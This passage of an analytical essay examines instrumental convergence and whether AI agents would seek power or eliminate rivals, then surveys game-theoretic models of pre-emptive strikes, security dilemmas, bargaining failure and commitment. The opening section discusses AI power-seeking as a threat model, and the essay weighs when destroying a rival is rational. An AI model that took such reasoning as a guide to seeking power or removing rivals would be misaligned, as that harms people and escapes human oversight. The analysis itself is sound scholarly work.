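Thorstad makes a similar distinction and adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise say that a nation-state that seeks power might not destroy all its competitors, because it might care at least a little about the people who live in them.

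One could reply that we can't assume an agent has such scruples if we don't know its goals. Tarsney suggests that, if we are truly ignorant of them, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency towards power may remain. Thorstad denies that we are this ignorant about agents with learned values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to blackmail or murder her as well hardly makes him more likely to harm her. Counting possible goals predicts behaviour only if the process that forms an agent's goals could easily have produced different ones.

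I think this is the best objection to treating the theorems as predictions, and Tarsney accepts part of it. He says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But the theorems still help explain why an agent without scruples would often find power useful.

Tarsney proves that, even for random goals, no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad will choose the first option, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that finds only one outcome good will choose the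 second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

Destroying a rival resembles ruling out one bad outcome, so it should appeal more to an agent that would be content with almost any other outcome. But such an agent also has a lot to lose if the attack goes wrong.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome they liked. Most agents would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well or the drawbacks were very large. If only B stands between A and near-absolute power, A could have a strong reason to remove B. In a world with many powers, A would still have to deal with the others after destroying B.

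### What to subtract from the gain

To decide whether to act on a reason, A has to subtract everything it would lose by acting from what it would gain. In the earlier example, A gained 20 by removing the risk of an attack by B and lost 1 by striking. Those figures and the ones below are invented.

| Effect of destroying B | Value to an indifferent A |
|---|---|
| No more risk of attack by B | +20 |
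| Cost of the attack | −1 |
| 10 per cent chance that B retaliates and A loses 100 | −10 |
| Lost trade | −6 |
| Lost knowledge | −2 |
| Hostility from other powers | −3 |
| Total | −2 |

A has a reason worth 20 to destroy B, but would do better to leave B alone. The last loss, which is easy to forget, arises because other powers can follow the same three-step argument as A, and once A has destroyed one neighbour, it looks to them more like a rival worth removing.

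If the chance of retaliation fell to 5 per cent, the total would rise to 3. Destroying B would then be better than doing nothing, but it still might not be the best choice. If A could disarm B at a loss of 2 and keep trading with it, that would be worth 18. A can have a reason to remove a rival even when every alternative is better.

### Trade with a weaker rival

Even a much stronger A can usually gain from trading with B, because of the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose that in one day A can grow 6 sacks of grain or make 6 tools, while B can grow 2 sacks or make 1 tool. A is better at both. But B gives up 2 sacks for every tool it makes, and A gives up only 1, so both gain if A sells tools to B at any price between 1 and 2 sacks per tool.

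Suppose A gives B 2 tools for 3 sacks of grain. A makes the tools in a third of a day, but would have needed half a day to grow the grain. B grows the grain in a day and a half, but would have needed two days to make the tools. Each side saves enough time to grow one more sack. If A destroys B, A loses this gain from every trade the two would have made.

The gain disappears if both sides give up the same amount of grain for each tool, or if transport and guarding against theft cost more than the trade is worth. The principle also assumes that A and B each keep what they have, so it doesn't compare trade with conquest. If A could take B's fields and farm them with its own spare labour, it might get more grain from them than it got by trading.

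A weaker partner may also consume more than it produces. Suppose B's people need 1 sack a day to live. If they grow 2, they can feed themselves and sell the rest. If they can grow only half a sack, someone has to supply the other half every day, and A loses by doing so unless it values B for some other reason. Working horses were in a similar position once farmers had tractors. They could still pull a plough, but on many farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

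If trade with B is unprofitable, that alone gives A no reason to attack. A can stop trading and leave B alone, which is better for A than a war unless B is dangerous or has something A wants. But profitable trade doesn't always make A safer, because B may spend its share of the gains on weapons.

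## When does fear make it rational to strike first?

B may buy those weapons only because it fears A, and A may then attack only because the weapons frighten it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, gives the best-known example of this. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to, so one of them may fire although neither wants a fight.

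Hobbes argued that distrust makes it reasonable to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether, even between people who reason well, a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side takes account of what the other fears. Later models show that it can, but only under certain conditions.

### The security dilemma

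In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that all want peace can frighten one another without meaning to. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can bar his windows without alarming his neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

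Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a peaceful state can limit itself to defensive ones, and its neighbours can see that it has. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

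| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is possible, but its preparation gives a warning | Safest |

Jervis thinks Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case. Both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew the other believed it. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defence an enormous advantage. So leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the truth. Jervis admits that his theory can't easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises.

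His example of weapons that look different comes from the Cold War. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's cities in retaliation, but they could also destroy its missiles in a first strike, so each side had reason to fear the other's. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate at the time to hit many military targets and were of little use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it wanted without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

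A state's vulnerability matters as well. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly, because it would still have time to act once an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not safely wait so long. Jervis concludes that a state able to survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

### How much fear is enough?

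A simple model shows how afraid A has to be before striking makes sense. It comes from *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou's online derivation of an argument about alien civilisations, but it applies to any two equal sides that have found each other. It needs four quantities:

- q is the chance that a strike succeeds.
- K is the cost of striking.
- M is the loss from being destroyed.
- r is the chance that the rival strikes.

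If A waits, B strikes with probability r and destroys A with probability q, so A's expected loss is rqM. If A strikes, it pays K. Its strike fails with probability 1 − q, and B then strikes back and destroys A with probability q. A's expected loss is therefore (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when

rqM > (1 − q)qM + K

Dividing both sides by qM gives the threshold:

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

Suppose that being destroyed costs A 100 and striking costs it 1, so K/M is 0.01.

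| Chance that a strike succeeds | A's choice | A's loss if B waits | A's loss if B strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wait | 0 | 90 |
| 0.9 | Strike | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | Wait | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | Strike | 22 | 22 |

When strikes nearly always work, A should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10/90, or about 0.11. When strikes usually fail, it should wait unless that chance is above 22/30, or about 0.73. Because the advantage of attacking differs, the same amount of fear can justify a strike in the first case but not the second, for an agent that cares only about survival.

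Making destruction worse hardly lowers the thresholds. If it were a million times worse, K/(qM) would fall almost to zero, but the thresholds would fall only to 0.10 and 0.70. A risks destruction whether it waits or strikes, so a larger M makes both options worse in the same proportion. So it is a mistake to argue that any risk of extinction, however small, makes it rational to strike first.

The estimate of r matters much more. The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded game theory, was certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war, and he wanted America to strike first. According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, he reportedly said in 1950, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?" If r is 1 and K/M is 0.01, the formula favours striking whenever a strike has more than a one in ten chance of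 success. His conclusion follows easily from his certainty, but he had no good grounds for it. The war never came, although we can't infer from this how likely it had been.

### Two stable outcomes

When q is 0.9, A and B each do best to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes. Peace and mutual attack are both stable because neither side gains by changing its choice alone, though both prefer peace to mutual attack.

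Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but he will stay at his post only if he trusts the others to stay at theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so trust would not help.

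Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B is hostile and will strike whatever A does. A's fear need not grow into certainty, although there is an argument that it must. A peaceful B is just as worried about A, so there may be a 10 per cent chance that it will strike out of fear, which raises the total risk to 19 per cent. A peaceful B can make the same calculation about A, which raises the risk to 27 per cent, and so on towards 100.

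The arithmetic is right, but *Dark Forest Theory* points out that it wrongly assumes the share of peaceful rivals willing to strike always equals the current level of fear. If every peaceful side strikes only once the risk of attack reaches 11 per cent, a 10 per cent risk moves none of them, and the risk stays at 10 per cent. If the chance of hostility were 12 per cent, all of them would strike at once.

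### Why small doubts can destroy peace

If peace and mutual attack are both stable, one way to judge which is more likely is to find the risk-dominant choice, which is the one that does better when the other side is equally likely to wait or strike. When q is 0.9, striking is risk-dominant because it loses 10 on average against such a rival, while waiting loses 45. When q is 0.3, waiting is risk-dominant because it loses 15, while striking loses 22.

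There is a reason to treat B as equally likely to strike or wait. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that if each player is slightly unsure of the payoffs, rational players end up making the risk-dominant choice, which is the best one under that assumption. Suppose A and B each estimate q with a small error and think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is hostile. If q is above about 0.91, A should strike even if every peaceful rival would wait. If q is below 0.1, A should wait even if B is certain to strike, because striking would endanger A more than it would protect it.

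Now suppose that A's estimate is just below 0.91. A would wait if it knew that a peaceful B would wait. But B's estimate is about as likely to be higher than A's as lower, so there is nearly an even chance that a peaceful B will estimate q to be above 0.91 and strike. That is far more risk than A can accept, so A strikes too.

B can work this out, so it has reason to strike at slightly lower estimates, and A then has reason to strike at lower ones still. The process stops at about 0.47, where an even chance that a peaceful B will strike is no longer enough to make A strike. The same reasoning works upwards from 0.1, where A waits because B will probably wait, and it also stops at about 0.47. Each side therefore strikes if its estimate is above that point and waits if it is below, however small the errors are.

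Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use this result to distinguish two incentives to attack. A predatory incentive is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. A pre-emptive incentive is what it would gain by attacking, rather than waiting, when its rival attacks. If both sides know all the payoffs, peace can last as long as neither has a predatory incentive. If they have small doubts, equal sides can keep the peace only when

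value of lasting peace − value of a surprise attack > value of attacking together − value of being surprised

A side has to lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it would gain by pre-empting an aggressive one. In the invented figures below, lasting peace is worth 100 to each side.

| Weapons | Surprise attack | Both attack | Being surprised | Loss from attacking a peaceful rival | Gain from pre-empting | Does peace survive small doubts? |
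|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 65 | 50 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Rifles | 75 | 45 | 10 | 25 | 35 | No |
| Nuclear | 20 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 5 | Yes |

With full information, peace could last in all three cases, because a surprise attack is always worth less than 100. But rifles make being surprised much worse, so they increase the need to pre-empt. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this may be why semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa while nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War. The nuclear case depends on war being ruinous for the attacker too. If a first strike could disarm the other side, the figures would be closer to those for rifles.

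Small doubts also change the case for sending peacekeepers. If both sides know all the payoffs, the prospect that peacekeepers will cut a war short makes attacking more attractive, because the threat of a long war deters attack. But peacekeepers also reduce the harm from a surprise attack. When the two sides are unsure of each other, this can reduce the need to pre-empt enough to preserve peace.

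### How a few aggressive rivals can alarm everyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied what happens when peaceful sides differ in how easily they take alarm. In their model, two governments each decide whether to buy new weapons. Buying them costs c, and each government knows only its own c. A government loses d if its rival arms and it does not, and gains a small amount μ if it alone arms. If p is the chance that its rival will arm, a government should arm when

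c < (1 − p)μ + pd

A government will arm whatever its rival does if the advantage of being the only one armed is greater than the cost of arming. Other governments would prefer that nobody armed, but they will arm if they think their rival is likely enough to do so.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1. Only 1 per cent of governments would then arm regardless. But a 1 per cent risk makes arming worthwhile for any government with a c below about 0.22, which raises the share to 2.2 per cent. The higher risk makes arming worthwhile for more governments, and the share rises to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3, then 7.3. After 17 rounds it reaches 100 per cent. Both governments are then certain to arm, although about 98 per cent of the time neither would have done so without fear of the other.

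The fear spreads because some governments are always only slightly more reluctant than those that have already decided to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it reaches everyone if the share of governments with a cost below c, multiplied by d, is at least c for every value of c. If the peaceful 99 per cent all had costs between 5 and 10, the spread would stop at once, since a 1 per cent risk doesn't justify a cost of 5. The spread also can't begin if everyone knows one side's true costs, because the distrust has to be mutual.

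In this process, each government has its own private reasons for arming and risk dominance plays no part, whereas in Carlsson and van Damme's, both sides misread the same fact.

Talking can help even when governments have such fear. Baliga and Sjöström found a stable outcome in which nearly all arms races are prevented by cheap talk, which is game theorists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. This outcome exists even though every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk, and then decides whether to arm.

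| Type of government | Announces | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest c) | Dove | Arms whatever its rival says |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Arms only if its rival says dove |
| Normal (highest c) | Dove | Arms only if its rival says hawk |

Fairly tough governments say "hawk" because they care most about doing the same as their rival, and saying it guarantees that they will. If both governments say "hawk", neither arms, but if only one does, both arm. Because the fairly tough say "hawk", the governments that say "dove" no longer include those through which fear of the very tough would have spread to normal governments. Two normal governments can therefore trust each other. A normal government will occasionally trust a very tough one and suffer for it, but if very tough governments are rare enough, the risk is worth taking, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty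 to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as a false dove because he signed a 1935 naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to keep. They count Ronald Reagan as a hawk whose harsh words about the Soviet Union did not prevent successful arms control talks later.

Cheap talk works less well against the fear of a first strike. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, each side would rather attack even a peaceful rival, and reassurance can't change that. Talk also can't solve the problem in Schelling's own formal model, where a side may attack because of a false alarm. Even sincere promises of peace don't make a faulty warning system more reliable.

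### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold of 0.11 applies when the two sides are equal and have found each other, and when a successful strike removes the danger. Changing these conditions usually strengthens the case for waiting.

If the sides are unequal, let a be the chance that A's strike succeeds and b the chance that B's does. A's threshold becomes 1 − a + K/(bM). If A is strong and B is weak, with a at 0.95 and b at 0.1, A's threshold is 0.15 and B's is about 0.91. A peaceful B will almost never strike first, so A has to fear only a hostile one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel likewise find that inequality can help peace if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to be an unattractive target. But if K were only a tenth as large for A, its threshold would fall to 0.06, so a strong side with cheap weapons may be quick to attack a weak one.

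If B has not found A, it can't attack, so r is close to zero for now. A failed strike would also reveal A's location to B, and even a successful one might reveal it to others. Assuming both sides have found each other therefore often overstates the case for striking.

The assumption that a successful strike removes the danger also lowers A's threshold. B may have submarines that A can't find, so suppose B still has a 30 per cent chance of destroying A after a successful strike. A's threshold then rises from 0.11 to 0.41. Schelling saw that larger arsenals could therefore make striking first less attractive, contrary to the usual advice about disarmament. If each missile in a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying one enemy missile, the victim will have one left on average when each side starts with 10, but about 100 when each starts with 1,000, enough for a terrible retaliation.

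The formula also gives A the same loss from striking whether or not B attacks too, as though A's blow always landed first, which can't be true for both sides. If each side is equally likely to land the first blow when both attack, A's threshold rises to about 0.20. If their missiles would cross in the air, striking doesn't protect A from an attack already under way, so waiting is always better in this model.

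An agent that cares about its rival must also be more afraid before it is rational to strike first. If A gives B's losses a twentieth of the weight it gives its own, its threshold for striking rises from 0.11 to about 0.16.

The model makes waiting look too safe because it allows only one decision, while a rival that A spares today can attack next year. A 5 per cent risk of attack each year becomes a 64 per cent risk over 20 years. This doesn't mean that A should strike now, because A can reconsider each year and may get some warning of an attack. But if B is growing stronger, a strike that would succeed today may fail by the time the warning comes.

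## Why do rational rivals not settle instead?

So far A has had to choose between striking and waiting, but it could also offer B a deal. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls the fact that wars still happen the central puzzle about war.

In his example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split between $31 for one side and $31 for the other. In general, if A would win a prize worth 1 with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b, they both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

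p − a and p + b

If A is stronger, it can insist on a larger share, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to war as long as fighting harms either of them. The range of such deals is wider if the sides dislike risk. The argument assumes that whoever decides on war also suffers the harm. A ruler who keeps the spoils while his soldiers die may prefer war to any deal, and Fearon sets such cases aside.

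The same puzzle arises when rivals fight out of fear. If A and B both want peace and each is afraid only of the other's fear, they could presumably talk. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to agree on peace if coordination were their only problem. Carlsson and van Damme's result gives some reason to doubt Fearon's view, although their players can't talk. Fearon looks for the explanation of war in private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems instead.

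### What each side hides

Each side knows things about its own weapons, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not. If both are sure of winning the $100, each expects $80 from war, and no split can give them both that much. Rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so sharing what they know could end the disagreement. But Fearon argues that each side has a reason to hide what it knows or lie about it.

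Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and Japan could not have explained its chances convincingly without revealing its plan of attack.

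A may also not know how much war would cost B. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would cost A 10. It would cost B either 10 or 40, and A thinks these equally likely. B will then settle for 40 if its costs are low and for 10 if they are high. A can demand 60, which B is sure to accept, or 90, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If B refuses, they fight, and war is worth 40 to A on average. Demanding 90 is therefore worth 65 on average, more than the certain 60, so a rational A demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

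In Fearon's model, A can't learn B's costs by asking, because B wants A to demand less whatever those costs are, and would say they were low even if they were high. By contrast, cheap talk could calm an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some governments cared most about matching their rival.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains as much about war as most theorists had assumed. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, but many of these wars continue. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning when the other side stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so.

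### Goods that nobody can divide

If rivals want something that can't be divided, there may be no share to offer the loser. Only one prince could take the throne of Spain, and the dispute over who it would be helped to start the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thinks indivisibility is seldom the obstacle, since states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts without a war.

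Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate explanation. If A would win a war with probability 0.7, the two sides could hold a lottery that gives A the good with probability 0.7. Both would have the same chances as in a war and would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway.

One rival's survival doesn't usually exclude the other's, so survival is not usually the indivisible good it appears to be. If only one of them could survive, a lottery would still be less destructive than a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

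### A promise is not enough

Rivals may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war because one of them will later have reason to break it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

The same can happen to states when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A and B want a good worth 1. Each wins it with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other does, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 to each side (0.7 − 0.1). No division can give both of them that much, so at least one always gains by attacking, even though both would do better to split the good evenly than to fight. In general, no peaceful division is safe if the advantage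 of striking first (here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 0.2).

Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because the powers that went to war in 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war.

### When one side is rising

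The balance of power can also shift because one side is growing. Suppose A and B divide a good worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both goods, and the war costs each side 0.1. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. For A,

war today = 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole good today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow B will be stronger and will offer A only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

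Both would do better if A took 1 today and 0.4 tomorrow. A would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and B would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from war. But tomorrow B could insist on 0.8, and A would have to give in. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides would like a guarantee against this but know that it would be worthless. So they fight, although neither is malicious or has made a mistake.

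If A's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5, it can count on getting 0.4 then. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.4 to A, which is enough for it to hold. The outcome also depends on who sets tomorrow's terms. Fearon assumes that the rising side does, while Powell assumes that the declining side does and can therefore claim everything the two sides save by not fighting.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | War today | Peace if B names tomorrow's terms | Peace if A names them |
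|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the last row A attacks either way. Powell's general condition is that peace is impossible if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than war would waste. Here that amount grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while war wastes 0.2. He shows that the advantage of striking first works in the same way, because a side that holds back gives that advantage to its rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power.

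Fearon points out that the declining side in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept, not an attack. Before 1914 Germany and Austria worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and a Russian promise of restraint would have meant little once Russia was strong enough to ignore it.

This makes the argument weaker for an agent that wants only to survive. Such an agent could accept 0.2 tomorrow, or nothing, if it stayed alive. It has a preventive reason to attack only if the bad peace threatens its life, for instance because B will take the land that feeds it, or if B is likely to destroy it even after it gives in. B might do that if destroying A had become easy.

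The example also assumes that a war today settles matters tomorrow, which it would not do if a defeated B recovered.

### Forces that survive a first strike

A gunslinger gains much less by shooting first if he knows that his victim will live long enough to shoot back. Missiles on hidden submarines deter states in the same way, provided that enough of them would survive an attack and that the attacker knows this and cares about the damage they would do to it. They take away the reward for a surprise attack but leave the dispute unsettled. If B is learning how to find A's submarines, A is again the declining side.

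If A wants only to survive, it gains nothing by firing back once B's missiles are on their way and A is certain to die. B may work this out and doubt A's threat to retaliate. A can reduce that doubt if some part of A would survive the attack and gain by retaliating, or if A makes retaliation automatic. But even a doubtful threat may deter B if B has a lot to lose.

Armed peace is also expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate how the cost of deterrence can be a separate cause of war. In his model, at least one of two patient rivals would rather fight if defence takes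 up 20 per cent of their combined resources every year and war would permanently destroy 15 per cent.

### Costly signals of goodwill

A peaceful side can try to prove its intentions by doing something that a hostile side would not do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this is possible. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate his model with these payoffs:

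| Type | Both cooperate | It exploits its rival | Its rival exploits it | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The two sides meet twice, and neither knows the other's type. Suppose each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, cooperating at the first meeting proves goodwill if the stakes there are between 0.4 and about 0.67 times those at the second. If the first stakes are lower, a hostile side will be tempted to cooperate so that it can exploit its rival later, and if they are higher, a benign side won't dare to cooperate.

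Kydd proved that there is always some suitable level, however little the two sides trust each other. But it can be hard to choose correctly. If the chance that the other side is benign is only 10 per cent, the range of suitable levels shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25.

Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Cooperative signals worked best when the stakes were moderate, as Kydd predicted. But benign pairs cooperated much less often than his model implies, and low initial trust reduced cooperation more than it implies. Because the players were not governments risking their armies, the experiment is better evidence about how people read signals than about how often states could reassure each other.

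Signals are most useful when rivals can start small. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of limited agreements, each of which tests the other side's good faith at little risk. This works for troop withdrawals, but not when the first test could be fatal.

A concession can also shift power to the rival. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Giving up weapons, like giving up islands, shows goodwill but can be dangerous.

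### Inspectors and enforcers

Inspection helps when the danger is what a rival might be hiding. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors check. But inspectors can't tell what a government will want in ten years. They may also learn where to aim a first strike, so a side that fears one has a reason to keep them out.

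In the example of the rising rival, inspection alone would not help, because A already knows everything. An agreement to limit B's growth would help if inspectors could catch a breach while A was still strong enough to respond. If B names tomorrow's terms, the limit would have to keep A's chance of winning at 0.4 or more. B has a reason to accept this, because otherwise A attacks today. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which removed a reason for those rivals to attack.

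An outside enforcer solves the problem more directly. If someone can force B to give A 0.4 tomorrow, A has no reason to attack today. The enforcer must be strong enough to make either side comply, and both must believe that it will act. *Dark Forest Theory* calculates how much punishment would deter a first strike. When strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, an attacker already has a 0.09 chance of dying in a return strike. If an enforcer adds another 0.81, the attacker's risk rises to 0.90. That equals the highest possible risk of waiting, so waiting is never riskier than attacking.

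If A is less afraid of B, a smaller threat from the enforcer is enough to deter it. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will strike, waiting carries a risk of 0.18, and the enforcer needs to add only about 0.09 to the risk of striking. But both sides then have reason to fear the enforcer, since it can destroy either of them. Hobbes thought peace was worth that danger, but states have rarely agreed with him.

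### When rivals meet again and again

Two sides that expect to go on dealing with each other can sometimes do without an enforcer, because each can punish the other. Suppose that in every round each side earns w if both hold back and p if both strike. A side that strikes a restrained rival earns g in that round, and the rival then strikes in every later round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Then:

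holding back for ever = w / (1 − δ)

striking now = g + δp / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (g − w) / (g − p)

The condition assumes that g is greater than w, that w is greater than p, and that a side struck while holding back does no better than when both strike. If w is 3, g is 5 and p is 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A side that strikes gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so it should hold back if it gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed, because each side does best to strike if it expects the other to strike in every round.

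The threat of punishment can't keep the peace if one blow removes the rival for good, since nobody is left to punish the attacker. Instead of the later payoff of 1, the attacker gets whatever it earns by living alone. If that is 3 or more, striking is better for every value of δ. Fearon makes this point about his gunslingers, whom the prospect of future dealings cannot help. Patience usually supports peace, but here it gives an agent more reason to want a dangerous rival gone.

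The attacker might still end up worse off if the rival was useful to it. If surviving alone is worth only 2 a round, because the attacker loses its trade with B, holding back is better once δ reaches 2/3. Others might also punish the attacker, and it may not know whether anyone is watching.

### Being the kind of agent that keeps agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a remedy that needs no punishment. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever it gains by doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with those it believes are also constrained maximisers, as long as it expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to be constrained, because others would then make agreements with it that they would not make with a straightforward maximiser.

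His argument depends on how well agents can tell whether others are constrained. Suppose the payoffs are again 3, 5 and 1, with 0 for an agent that holds back while the other strikes. Suppose also that half the agents are constrained, and that two constrained agents recognise each other 80 per cent of the time. If straightforward maximisers fool constrained agents 20 per cent of the time, constrained agents average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If they fool them 40 per cent of the time, constrained agents average 1.6 and straightforward maximisers 1.8.

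The break-even point is 32 per cent, but it falls to about 6 per cent if misplaced trust loses 20 instead of earning nothing. Rivals that could destroy each other would therefore have to judge each other's dispositions very accurately before Gauthier's advice was safe. That may be possible for computer programs that can inspect each other's code, but it is hard for governments.

Many philosophers object that even a perfectly readable agent may find it rational to break the agreement when the time comes to keep it. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit denied this. He imagined a man who faces an armed robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence.

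In the case of the rising rival, if B could make itself an agent that keeps its word, it could promise A 0.4 tomorrow, A would not attack, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. B therefore has a good reason to want that disposition today. Tomorrow, when A is weak, B can get 0.8 by breaking its promise. Gauthier thinks a rational B would still keep it. If Parfit is right, B will keep it only if it has changed itself in a way it can't undo, and A has to be able to see that it has.

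## Does the argument hold between civilisations that cannot talk?

Most remedies for mutual fear only work if rivals can talk, or at least watch each other. Civilisation A can't rely on a promise it can't hear. If civilisation B were 200 light years away, a question and its answer would take 400 years, and A would learn of a broken deal 200 years after it happened, too late to enforce it.

The best-known argument for striking first assumes that civilisations cannot talk. It comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The character Luo Ji compares the universe to a forest at night in which every civilisation is an armed hunter. The hunters move silently because others may be near, and they shoot anyone they find. This offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of aliens although the universe has so many planets.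 On this account, civilisations keep quiet because those that announce themselves are destroyed.

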